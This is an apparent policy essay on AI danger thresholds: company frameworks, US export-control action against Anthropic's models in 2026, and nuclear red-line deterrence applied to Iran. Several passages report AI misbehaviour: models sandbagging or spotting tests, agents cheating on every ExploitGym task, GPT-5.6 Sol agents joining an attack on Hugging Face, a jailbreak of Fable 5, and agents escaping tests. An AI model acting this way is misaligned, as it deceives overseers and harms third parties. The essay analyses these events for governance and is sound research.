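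OpenAI sets out its voluntary rules in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and publishes a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. The voluntary framework addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The legal one adopts California's much lower figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion. Yet its highest tier for hacking uses nearly the same words as the highest threshold in the voluntary framework. OpenAI therefore chose the same ability as its threshold in both documents, even though the damage at stake differs more than a hundredfold.

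Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary too, and the company handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets "critical capability levels". OpenAI has two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. The table compares the three companies' own policies.

| Area | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
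|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | None | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks given only a general goal | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon. A second threshold covers replacing the rare experts needed for a novel one | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one with laboratory equipment and no human help | Helps groups with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
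| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Speeds AI progress well beyond historical rates, or could do the work of any Google team that improves AI at similar cost |

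The companies agree most on biological weapons, where both Anthropic and OpenAI distinguish help for novices from help with new weapons. They differ most on hacking. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for it, but SB 53 counts some cyberattacks as catastrophic risks, and the company must address those in its compliance framework.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for AI research are much further apart than they look. Anthropic illustrates normal progress with a year in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Progress at double speed, Anthropic's threshold, would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times. OpenAI's measure, a generation in a fifth of the time, would fit five years into one, for a gain of about 59,000 times. A company working at triple speed would cross Anthropic's threshold but could still be well short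 of OpenAI's speed measure, though OpenAI might judge that it had crossed the Critical threshold by building a superhuman researcher. A foreign government would get very different answers from the two companies about when they would consider automated AI research dangerous.

### How the thresholds have moved since 2025

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. It reduced its risk levels to two, gave AI self-improvement its own category and moved political persuasion out of the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable precautions.

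Anthropic has revised its policy seven times since the start of 2025. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a set of plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not promise to follow alone. It redefined its AI research threshold in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic reasons that steady progress gives little cause to expect a runaway acceleration, but admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

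Google DeepMind published new versions of its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The latest is stricter, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It added a lower tier, so that the company assesses and reduces some risks before they become critical, and it raised the security standard for models that people could misuse.

Two of the companies also have rules for what happens if a competitor goes ahead. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong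 case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic goes ahead despite a high industry-wide risk, on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk, its board and an independent trust must approve the risk report. Google DeepMind has no equally prominent rule, but ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, notes Google DeepMind's view that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them.

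These clauses resemble the trust dilemma between states, in which each side holds back only while it expects the other to. They are also reasonable from a company's point of view. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stop, the least careful will determine how fast AI advances. But the clauses make the thresholds depend on events abroad. If a Chinese laboratory released a model with Critical hacking ability and weak safeguards, OpenAI's rule would let it relax its own safeguards. A rival state's own companies could therefore change the American threshold that the state was trying to identify.

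### The first model past a Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework required staff to "halt further development" of a model that reached a Critical threshold until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, the company had to decide how to apply this rule.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company's largest planned training run was on hold and that the framework would change. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. On 3 September, 27 days after the first warning,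 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra.

The framework allowed this because the halt was to last only until OpenAI had specified safeguards it considered good enough. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted that the 2025 version left those safeguards unspecified. The threshold still led OpenAI to begin monitoring all of Astra's work with tools, and the company estimates that such monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation of the activity it covers. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, but that followed the attack on Hugging Face.

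A foreign government that took "halt further development" literally would have expected OpenAI to stop. Instead, OpenAI partially slowed down and then went ahead with a release, while it was already rewriting the rule. In the same month, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

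### Why the tests can mislead

A capability threshold also depends on how well testers bring out what a model can do, which researchers call elicitation. If they give the model poor instructions or too few attempts, they will underestimate its abilities. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its policy and found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model try many times and keeping the best result, though it thought a substantial underestimate unlikely. A model that solves a task in 10 per cent of attempts has about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. The second figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked. OpenAI therefore treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

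Some models can also tell when someone is testing them, and might then hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than they otherwise would. This matters for an experiment in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had been taking, and planted tempting targets in the security systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, which may well be true. But a model that recognised the trap would also score zero, and OpenAI does not report how often Astra suspected one.

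Capability scores can also be too high. In July, the agents found ways to cheat on every ExploitGym task, and counting those cheats as solutions would have overstated their skill at the tasks.

A benchmark is saturated when models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer show which of them is stronger. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. Newer questions make leaked answers less likely, but 20 of them give only a rough estimate. If a model succeeded on 10, the usual 95 per cent margin of error would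 be about 22 percentage points. OpenAI also had experts test Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

When models saturate a test, companies have to rely more on judgement. OpenAI explains that failing some tests can rule out a dangerous ability, but passing them does not show that a model has it. Once a model passes, the company has to decide by other means. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

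Finally, a model can become more capable after testing when someone gives it better tools or scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, keep notes and act. Small gains can matter a great deal in long tasks. A model that has an 80 per cent chance of completing each step of a ten-step attack completes the whole attack about 11 per cent of the time. If better tools raise the chance for each step to 95 per cent, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. In late September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added a description of "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's safety documentation. Under the Commission's guidance, everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run counts as one model, so even a much more capable version may not count as a new one.

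### How close to danger, and how readable?

Despite these faults, OpenAI's hacking threshold singled out one model among dozens above 10^25 FLOP for a specific reason for concern, which no compute threshold could have done. A government official abroad could understand that reason without knowing anything about Astra's training.

A model's abilities are still only part of the danger it poses. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, had reached only the High threshold. Astra reached the higher Critical threshold, but it took no part in the attack and behaved far better in OpenAI's tests. It therefore seemed less likely to misbehave, though it would be more useful to criminals. Anthropic tries to capture more of the danger with another threshold, for possible sabotage by AI systems. This threshold depends on how heavily people rely on the systems and how much access the systems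 have, as well as what they can do.

The drawback is that outsiders have to interpret the wording. Reasonable experts could disagree about which systems count as "hardened", what number counts as "many" and what help is "meaningful". The companies also decide close cases themselves, using evidence they may not publish in full. Even when a government writes the test, it may keep the details from rivals, as the US government does with its classified benchmark for hacking.

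Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter and tests for the final judgement, which avoids much of this. A developer cannot easily hide a large training run by choosing a convenient threshold, and regulators can concentrate their testing on a few dozen models. If 30 harmless models exceed the compute threshold and the tests clear 90 per cent of them, only three face unnecessary restrictions. The AI Act already works partly this way, since it requires developers to evaluate models above 10^25 FLOP.

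However, the errors of the two stages compound. If the filter selects 80 per cent of dangerous models and the tests identify 90 per cent of those selected, regulators will find 72 per cent of all dangerous models. Designation is meant for the models that the filter misses, which are not tested unless somebody looks for them.

The combination also helps a regulator more than it helps a foreign government. A foreign government can see the compute figure at which testing begins, but what follows depends largely on the developer's own tests, measured against a threshold the developer wrote. The Commission could change this by using its power to evaluate models itself. If it designated a model below 10^25 FLOP and published its reasons, foreign governments would learn which ability it considers serious enough to justify designation despite the model's low compute.

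## Does the statute show where the government will act?

In June 2026 the US government used a confidential letter under export-control law to force one of the world's most capable AI models off the market three days after its release. Neither a compute threshold nor California's safety law played any part. A rival that wants to know when a government will act has to look beyond the AI statutes, and should first check which government enacted them.

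### Whose law, and which work it leaves out

The US Constitution leaves foreign policy and defence to the federal government. California can make a company publish a safety framework, but only federal officials can threaten another country or promise it restraint, and they did not write SB 53. The same is true of New York and Illinois. The EU conducts some foreign policy, but its member states must normally agree on it unanimously.

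The AI Act also leaves out the projects a rival would fear most. Article 2 exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. The preamble's reasons are that national security remains the member states' responsibility and that international law is a better framework for rules on lethal force. If a European defence ministry trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, solely for its own cyber command, it would almost certainly not have to notify the Commission, and the model would not appear on the Commission's public list. South Korea's law has a similar exemption for AI used only for defence or security.

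SB 53 has no general military exemption, but it defers to the federal government in several ways. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity. Developers may redact their published documents to protect national security. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

For now, these gaps probably hide more about use than about training. The leading models come from companies that sell to the public, and armed forces buy access to them. OpenAI, for instance, has a contract to provide AI services on the US Defense Department's classified systems. A rival might learn that such a model had crossed a threshold, but not what the military did with it. But a secret government project to build superintelligence, which Katzke and Futerman worry about, could remain hidden throughout.

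### The contest over the state thresholds

The state thresholds may not last, because the Trump administration wants to limit what states can require of AI companies. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Colorado's law has no compute threshold, so the case does not directly affect the 10^26 threshold, but it shows that the federal government will challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal SB 53, but Congress can preempt it, meaning override it with federal law.

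In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a discussion draft that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily preempt certain state laws. If a final version covered SB 53, California's threshold would stop applying and could come back into force when the preemption expired. A foreign government could therefore see the threshold change even though California's view of the danger had not.

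A threshold in federal law would much more plausibly represent the position of the United States than one in state law, since Congress also funds the armed forces and helps shape foreign policy. But Congress could override the state thresholds without setting one of its own.

By late summer, members of Congress had also introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls both early attempts at the problem. It recommends that Congress let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Foreign governments would learn more from such a law than from SB 53, even if the law named no amount of compute, because it would define when Washington may stop a model.

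The November 2026 midterm elections have left Congress little time to pass legislation. Bills that it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### A secret test in place of a number

Trump revoked Biden's order, which had set a public threshold of 10^26 operations. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides how well a model must do on the benchmark to count as a "covered frontier model".

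The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public one.

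The benchmark covers only cyber capability. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen, or do AI research without people, would not qualify on those grounds. The order also does not specify what happens if officials dislike what they find during the 30 days, and it expressly rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models.

Even so, a government test of hacking ability comes closer to a danger line than anything in SB 53, because a public authority sets the threshold and bases it on an ability it fears. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights praises the benchmark for this reason and considers it a firmer basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. It objects that the administration laid the groundwork for a mandatory system and then declined to make it mandatory.

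### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could access either product, inside or outside the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both products down for everyone.

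European users lost access to Fable 5, along with other users, because of a decision by the US government. The European Commission has its own power to have a dangerous model withdrawn under Article 93 of the AI Act.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

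Commerce then lifted the controls in two steps. A second letter, on 26 June, let listed organisations use Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

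| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis for the government's part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump orders a classified benchmark and a voluntary review | Executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for access by foreign nationals | Export-control letter |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 | Second export-control letter |
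| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners | Government request |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both Anthropic products | Commerce decision |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | Government clearance |

### What set the government off

The government has not published its reasons, so the best account of them comes from Anthropic, the company it acted against. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the letter to a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

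Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's own small models. If the government was worried about the ability described in Amazon's report, it should have worried about a large part of the industry too, and foreigners could already get the same help from a Chinese model.

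There is a better case for the government's action. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and than all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is the same model with a set of safeguards. An official who learned that researchers had found one gap in the safeguards three days after the release might reasonably worry about larger, unreported gaps. Those could expose the dangerous capabilities the safeguards were meant to block, even though the first gap was harmless.

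The action on Mythos may also have had political motives. The Center for American Progress points out that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". The think tank concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it sees little reason to give this one the benefit of the doubt. A foreign analyst would have to judge how much the June letter reflected fear of the model rather than hostility to the company.

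OpenAI's experience that month suggests that the fear was real. On 26 June it announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it would start with a limited preview of its new models. About 20 companies took part. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their names with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

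The restriction lasted 13 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. The administration cleared the model for broad release on 8 July, and OpenAI released it the next day. The standards that Trump's order called for were still unfinished at the time.

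OpenAI agreed to a request before release and Anthropic received an order afterwards, but the concern in both cases was hacking. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, cites the two cases as proof that the voluntary order had created an involuntary licensing system. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, likewise describes the government as using the voluntary system to shape both releases. That description fits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reasonably well but Anthropic's Fable 5 less well, because the June order gave officials no power to stop anything and they had to rely on export law for that power.

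### Would any published threshold have predicted it?

Neither company has disclosed how much computation it used for these models, but the events can be explained without those figures. Fable 5's training compute was the same on 12 June, when the government blocked it, as on 30 June, when the government lifted the block. Between those dates, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about jailbreaks.

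Washington's interventions in June concerned two families of models, out of about 30 that Epoch AI expects to exceed California's threshold of 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. A foreign analyst who knew only that a model had crossed that threshold should therefore have put the chance of such an intervention at very roughly one in 15.

The companies' own capability thresholds would not have helped a rival much either in predicting where the government would act. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below its Critical threshold for hacking because the model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own. The government asked for a restricted release anyway. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for hacking, so a rival would have found no warning there.

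The United States came close to using a compute threshold to control exports of AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on the spread of advanced AI that would have required a licence to export the weights, or parameters, of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The Trump administration rescinded it that May. Had the rule survived, it would have shown foreign governments how much training compute a model needed before Washington wanted to control who received it. But the rule would have covered only copies of the weights, whereas in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the ability to send a model questions over the internet.

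Anthropic noted after the episode that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says the bypass in Amazon's report would score low on the first two. If the US government adopted a public scale like this and named the score at which it would intervene, foreign governments could learn far more from it than from the 10^26 threshold. But the scale is still a draft, and the companies writing it have an obvious interest in setting a high threshold for intervention.

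### A power that may not survive a court

The June letter also leaves doubt about whether the government could do the same again. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. The public knows about the June letter because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg published the text four days later.

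The letter relied on two provisions, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the restriction covered nearly all foreigners, including British and Japanese users, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. The legal basis and the scope therefore did not single out a rival.

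The legal difficulty is whether using a model counts as exporting it. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a person who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its weights or code. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

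Commerce's best reply would be that a foreign laboratory could use the answers for distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The *Harvard Law Review* essay disputes this reply. The rules exclude compiled software even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, so the possibility of laborious copying has not counted as a release before.

The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the courts with nothing to decide. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the action and had not needed to. One department can evidently act alone and within hours. That makes the threat of action more credible, since few people can delay it, but the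 action may reflect the judgement of that department rather than the whole government.

### The framework since August

The agencies met their deadline. An official announced in early August that the voluntary framework was complete, but the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

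Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The records include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

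The government withheld the review framework under three exemptions. One protects classified information, so at least part of this voluntary arrangement with private companies is apparently classified. Another mainly protects internal deliberations and legal advice, which is a poor fit for a finished document that officials have shown to outsiders. The large AI companies have read it, but open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

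By mid-October, the public still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner (2026) lists both questions as unresolved in *The Many Open Questions*. An ally such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models before release, has as much reason as China to want answers.

The government may also now be publishing less from its own testing. In June, Senator Ted Budd's office wrote to the administration about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). If those reports are right, foreign governments have lost one of the few official American assessments of what particular models can do.

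### Is the secrecy justified?

Some secrecy about the tests is clearly justified. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, as may have happened with ExploitBench. The scores would then be a poor measure of what a model can do. The questions might also reveal which software weaknesses the NSA knows about.

A secret threshold also leaves officials free to use their judgement. A company that knew the threshold could aim to score just below it, and officials would find it awkward to act against a model that had officially fallen short. The Fable 5 case gives this argument some weight, because the government was reacting to a gap in the safeguards that researchers found after release, which no benchmark of the model's raw ability would have revealed.

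These arguments justify hiding the test questions and keeping some discretion, but not hiding which abilities worry the government or that a given model has been designated. OpenAI publicly describes its Critical threshold for hacking without publishing the tests, and readers can understand roughly what it fears. The NSA could do the same, and could also name a covered model after its release, when the company has nothing left to gain from adjusting the score.

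The Center for American Progress concludes that the framework currently offers no comfort to the public, to allies "or even adversaries". The NSA director can also raise or lower the secret threshold without announcing it, so foreign rivals can't tell whether it has changed. The classified test may well track the danger of hacking better than any public measure, since few organisations know more about hacking than the NSA. But a foreign government would have to trust the agency that spies on it to have got the test right. Some deterrence theorists see advantages in leaving an opponent uncertain, but usually about how a government will respond, not about what the opponent must avoid doing.

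### Foreign users, or a model nobody controls?

The government's actions in June still show that it was worried about who would use the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that when Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks" that the models now presented. In export law, diversion means that a controlled item reaches someone who is not supposed to have it.

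The order in which the products came back fits this. Commerce first allowed Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of organisations it trusted. Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, had to wait four more days because anyone in the world could sign up for it. A government that mainly feared the model itself would probably have allowed Fable 5 first.

Loss of control is a different danger, which limits on foreign users do little to address. An AI agent can escape from a test even when everyone present is an American citizen. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for release on 8 July, within days of the attack on Hugging Face, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took part. CAISI's testers had been considering whether the model was safe to release to the public, but the attack came from inside the company that built it.

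That attack might have led Washington to draw a line about control as well. According to Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, the White House was working with AI companies on new safety measures by August, but it kept those secret too, and lawmakers criticized its approach as "ad-hoc".

To Beijing, the June letter would look much more like the old American limits on computer exports than a sign that the US government feared its own technology, although those limits had a published numerical threshold and the letter did not. The letter denied foreigners a powerful tool and barely affected the American effort to build a better one. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the two products for two weeks, which may have slowed some of its work, but its American staff could keep training the next model. A country that wanted to win a race could have sent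 the same letter, so it gives a rival little reason to think that the United States would stop if others did.

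## What must a red line do to deter a rival, and do these statutes do it?

Nobody outside the US government could have known in advance what would prompt the June letter, but a limit can only deter a rival that knows about it before reaching it. Since the early nuclear age, strategists have studied what makes such limits effective. By their standards, the European and Californian thresholds are precise but lack most of what a limit needs to deter a rival.

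### Conspicuous limits and costly promises

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can settle on the same choice without talking if one option stands out. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't contact each other. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. The station's only advantage was that each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such options focal points and thought that enemies use them to keep wars limited. Two armies can settle on using no gas without negotiating, but to allow some gas they would have to agree on how much and where.

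Schelling also pointed out that a threat contains a promise. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that standing still will prevent the shot. A government that draws a red line therefore also gives some assurance about what it will tolerate short of the line.

The rival must also believe the threat. James Fearon, a political scientist, distinguished two ways a government can show in advance that it means what it says. It can sink costs, by spending money or effort that it cannot recover, or it can tie its hands, by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or politically ruinous to abandon. In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders generally do better by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely because a leader who cannot back down may have to fight. Either signal persuades only if a government that was bluffing would be unwilling to send it.

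Even a sincere threat can fail if the rival finds a way around the line. In 2017 the political scientists Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller identified four weaknesses that countries seeking nuclear weapons exploit. If a line is arbitrary, with nothing obvious separating one side from the other, the rival can go slightly over it and dare its opponent to fight over something minor. If the line is imprecise, the rival can argue that its action doesn't count. If it is unverifiable, the rival can cross it in secret. And if it is incomplete, the rival can get what it wants without crossing it.

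Lebovic (2016) observes in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that India called its 1974 nuclear test peaceful, and that other countries reacted much more mildly to it than to India's military test in 1998. Israel acquired nuclear weapons without openly testing one, so a line drawn at testing would have missed it.

### Israel's line on Iranian uranium

To make fuel for a bomb, a country normally has to enrich uranium, raising the share of uranium-235 from its natural level of under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent. Iran enriched its uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. A country that has reached 20 per cent has already done about nine-tenths of the work of getting to 90 per cent, according to Allison (2013), in *Did Obama best Bibi's red line?*.

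On 27 September 2012 Israel's prime minister drew a red line across a drawing of a bomb at the UN General Assembly. Netanyahu (2012), in *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York*, demanded that Iran stop before it had enough medium-enriched (20 per cent) uranium to make one bomb after further enrichment. He chose that stage because he thought it was the last at which anyone could still enforce the line. He said Iran could make a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom, which might never be found, but enrichment needed big industrial plants, the only nuclear installations that "we can definitely see and credibly target".

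Netanyahu gave no figure in kilograms and did not say what Israel would do if Iran crossed his red line. The Forward's *Israel’s Credibility on Line Over Iran Threats* put the limit at 240 to 250 kilograms, and Davenport and Kimball (2013), in *The August IAEA Report on Iran*, took the speech to mean that Israel would attack if Iran crossed the line. But Hibbs (2013), writing in May in *Iran’s Nuclear Advance*, noted that nobody had publicly confirmed a specific line, and that about 200 kilograms might be enough for a bomb, depending on how Iran arranged its centrifuges.

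Israel also had a poor record of enforcing such lines, and Graham Allison lists earlier ones in Foreign Policy's *Red Lines in the Sand*. It had called an Iranian civilian power reactor "unacceptable" until the reactor started running. In 2004 Israel drew the line at the technical ability to operate an enrichment plant, then at enrichment itself, and by 2006 at enrichment beyond "a limited number of cascades" (linked groups of centrifuges). Iran crossed each line, and Israel then announced another.

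This time Iran stayed below the line. Just before the speech it had 91 kilograms of 20 per cent uranium available for further enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *The August 2012 IAEA Report on Iran* (2012). The stock reached 167 kilograms by February 2013 and 182 by May, then grew slowly to 196 in November (Arms Control Association, *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2013). Iran kept producing the uranium and by August 2013 had made 372 kilograms in total, well over the limit, but it had set aside about half for conversion to uranium oxide, a powder that centrifuges cannot use.

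Whether powder should count was disputed. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, argued in spring 2013 that Iran had already crossed the line, because it could turn 80 kilograms of powder back into gas in about a week. According to The Forward, Netanyahu's office replied only that he had described Iran as still approaching the line. Davenport and Kimball cite an expert assessment that Iran might lose as much as 60 per cent of the material in converting it back. Even with that loss, the roughly 185 kilograms set aside by August could have yielded about 74 kilograms of gas. That would have brought the total stock to 260 kilograms, just over the limit, though international inspectors would probably have noticed the attempt.

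### What advanced while the stock stood still

Iran made much faster progress on things that the line did not cover. The figures in this table come from Davenport and Kimball.

| | May 2013 | August 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% uranium available as gas | 182 kg | 185.8 kg | +2% |
| 3.5% uranium in stock | 6,357 kg | 6,774 kg | +7% |
| First-generation centrifuges installed in the main halls at Natanz | 13,555 | 15,416 | +14% |
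| Advanced centrifuges installed there | 689 | 1,008 | +46% |

Many of these machines, including all the advanced ones, were not yet running. But the advanced model could enrich uranium up to five times as fast as the old one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran has boosted uranium enrichment capacity, report says*. Iran was also building a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium, another bomb fuel, without enriched uranium.

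More and better centrifuges made the 20 per cent stock less important. Albright (2014), in *Negotiations On Iran’s Nuclear Program*, estimated that Iran, using all its installed centrifuges, would need at least 1 to 1.6 months to make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb if it had the stock, and 1.9 to 2.2 months if it had none. Removing the stock that Israel had told the world to watch would therefore have delayed Iran by less than a month. Albright still thought the extra weeks valuable, because inspectors were by then visiting the plants every day and other governments would have had more time to react.

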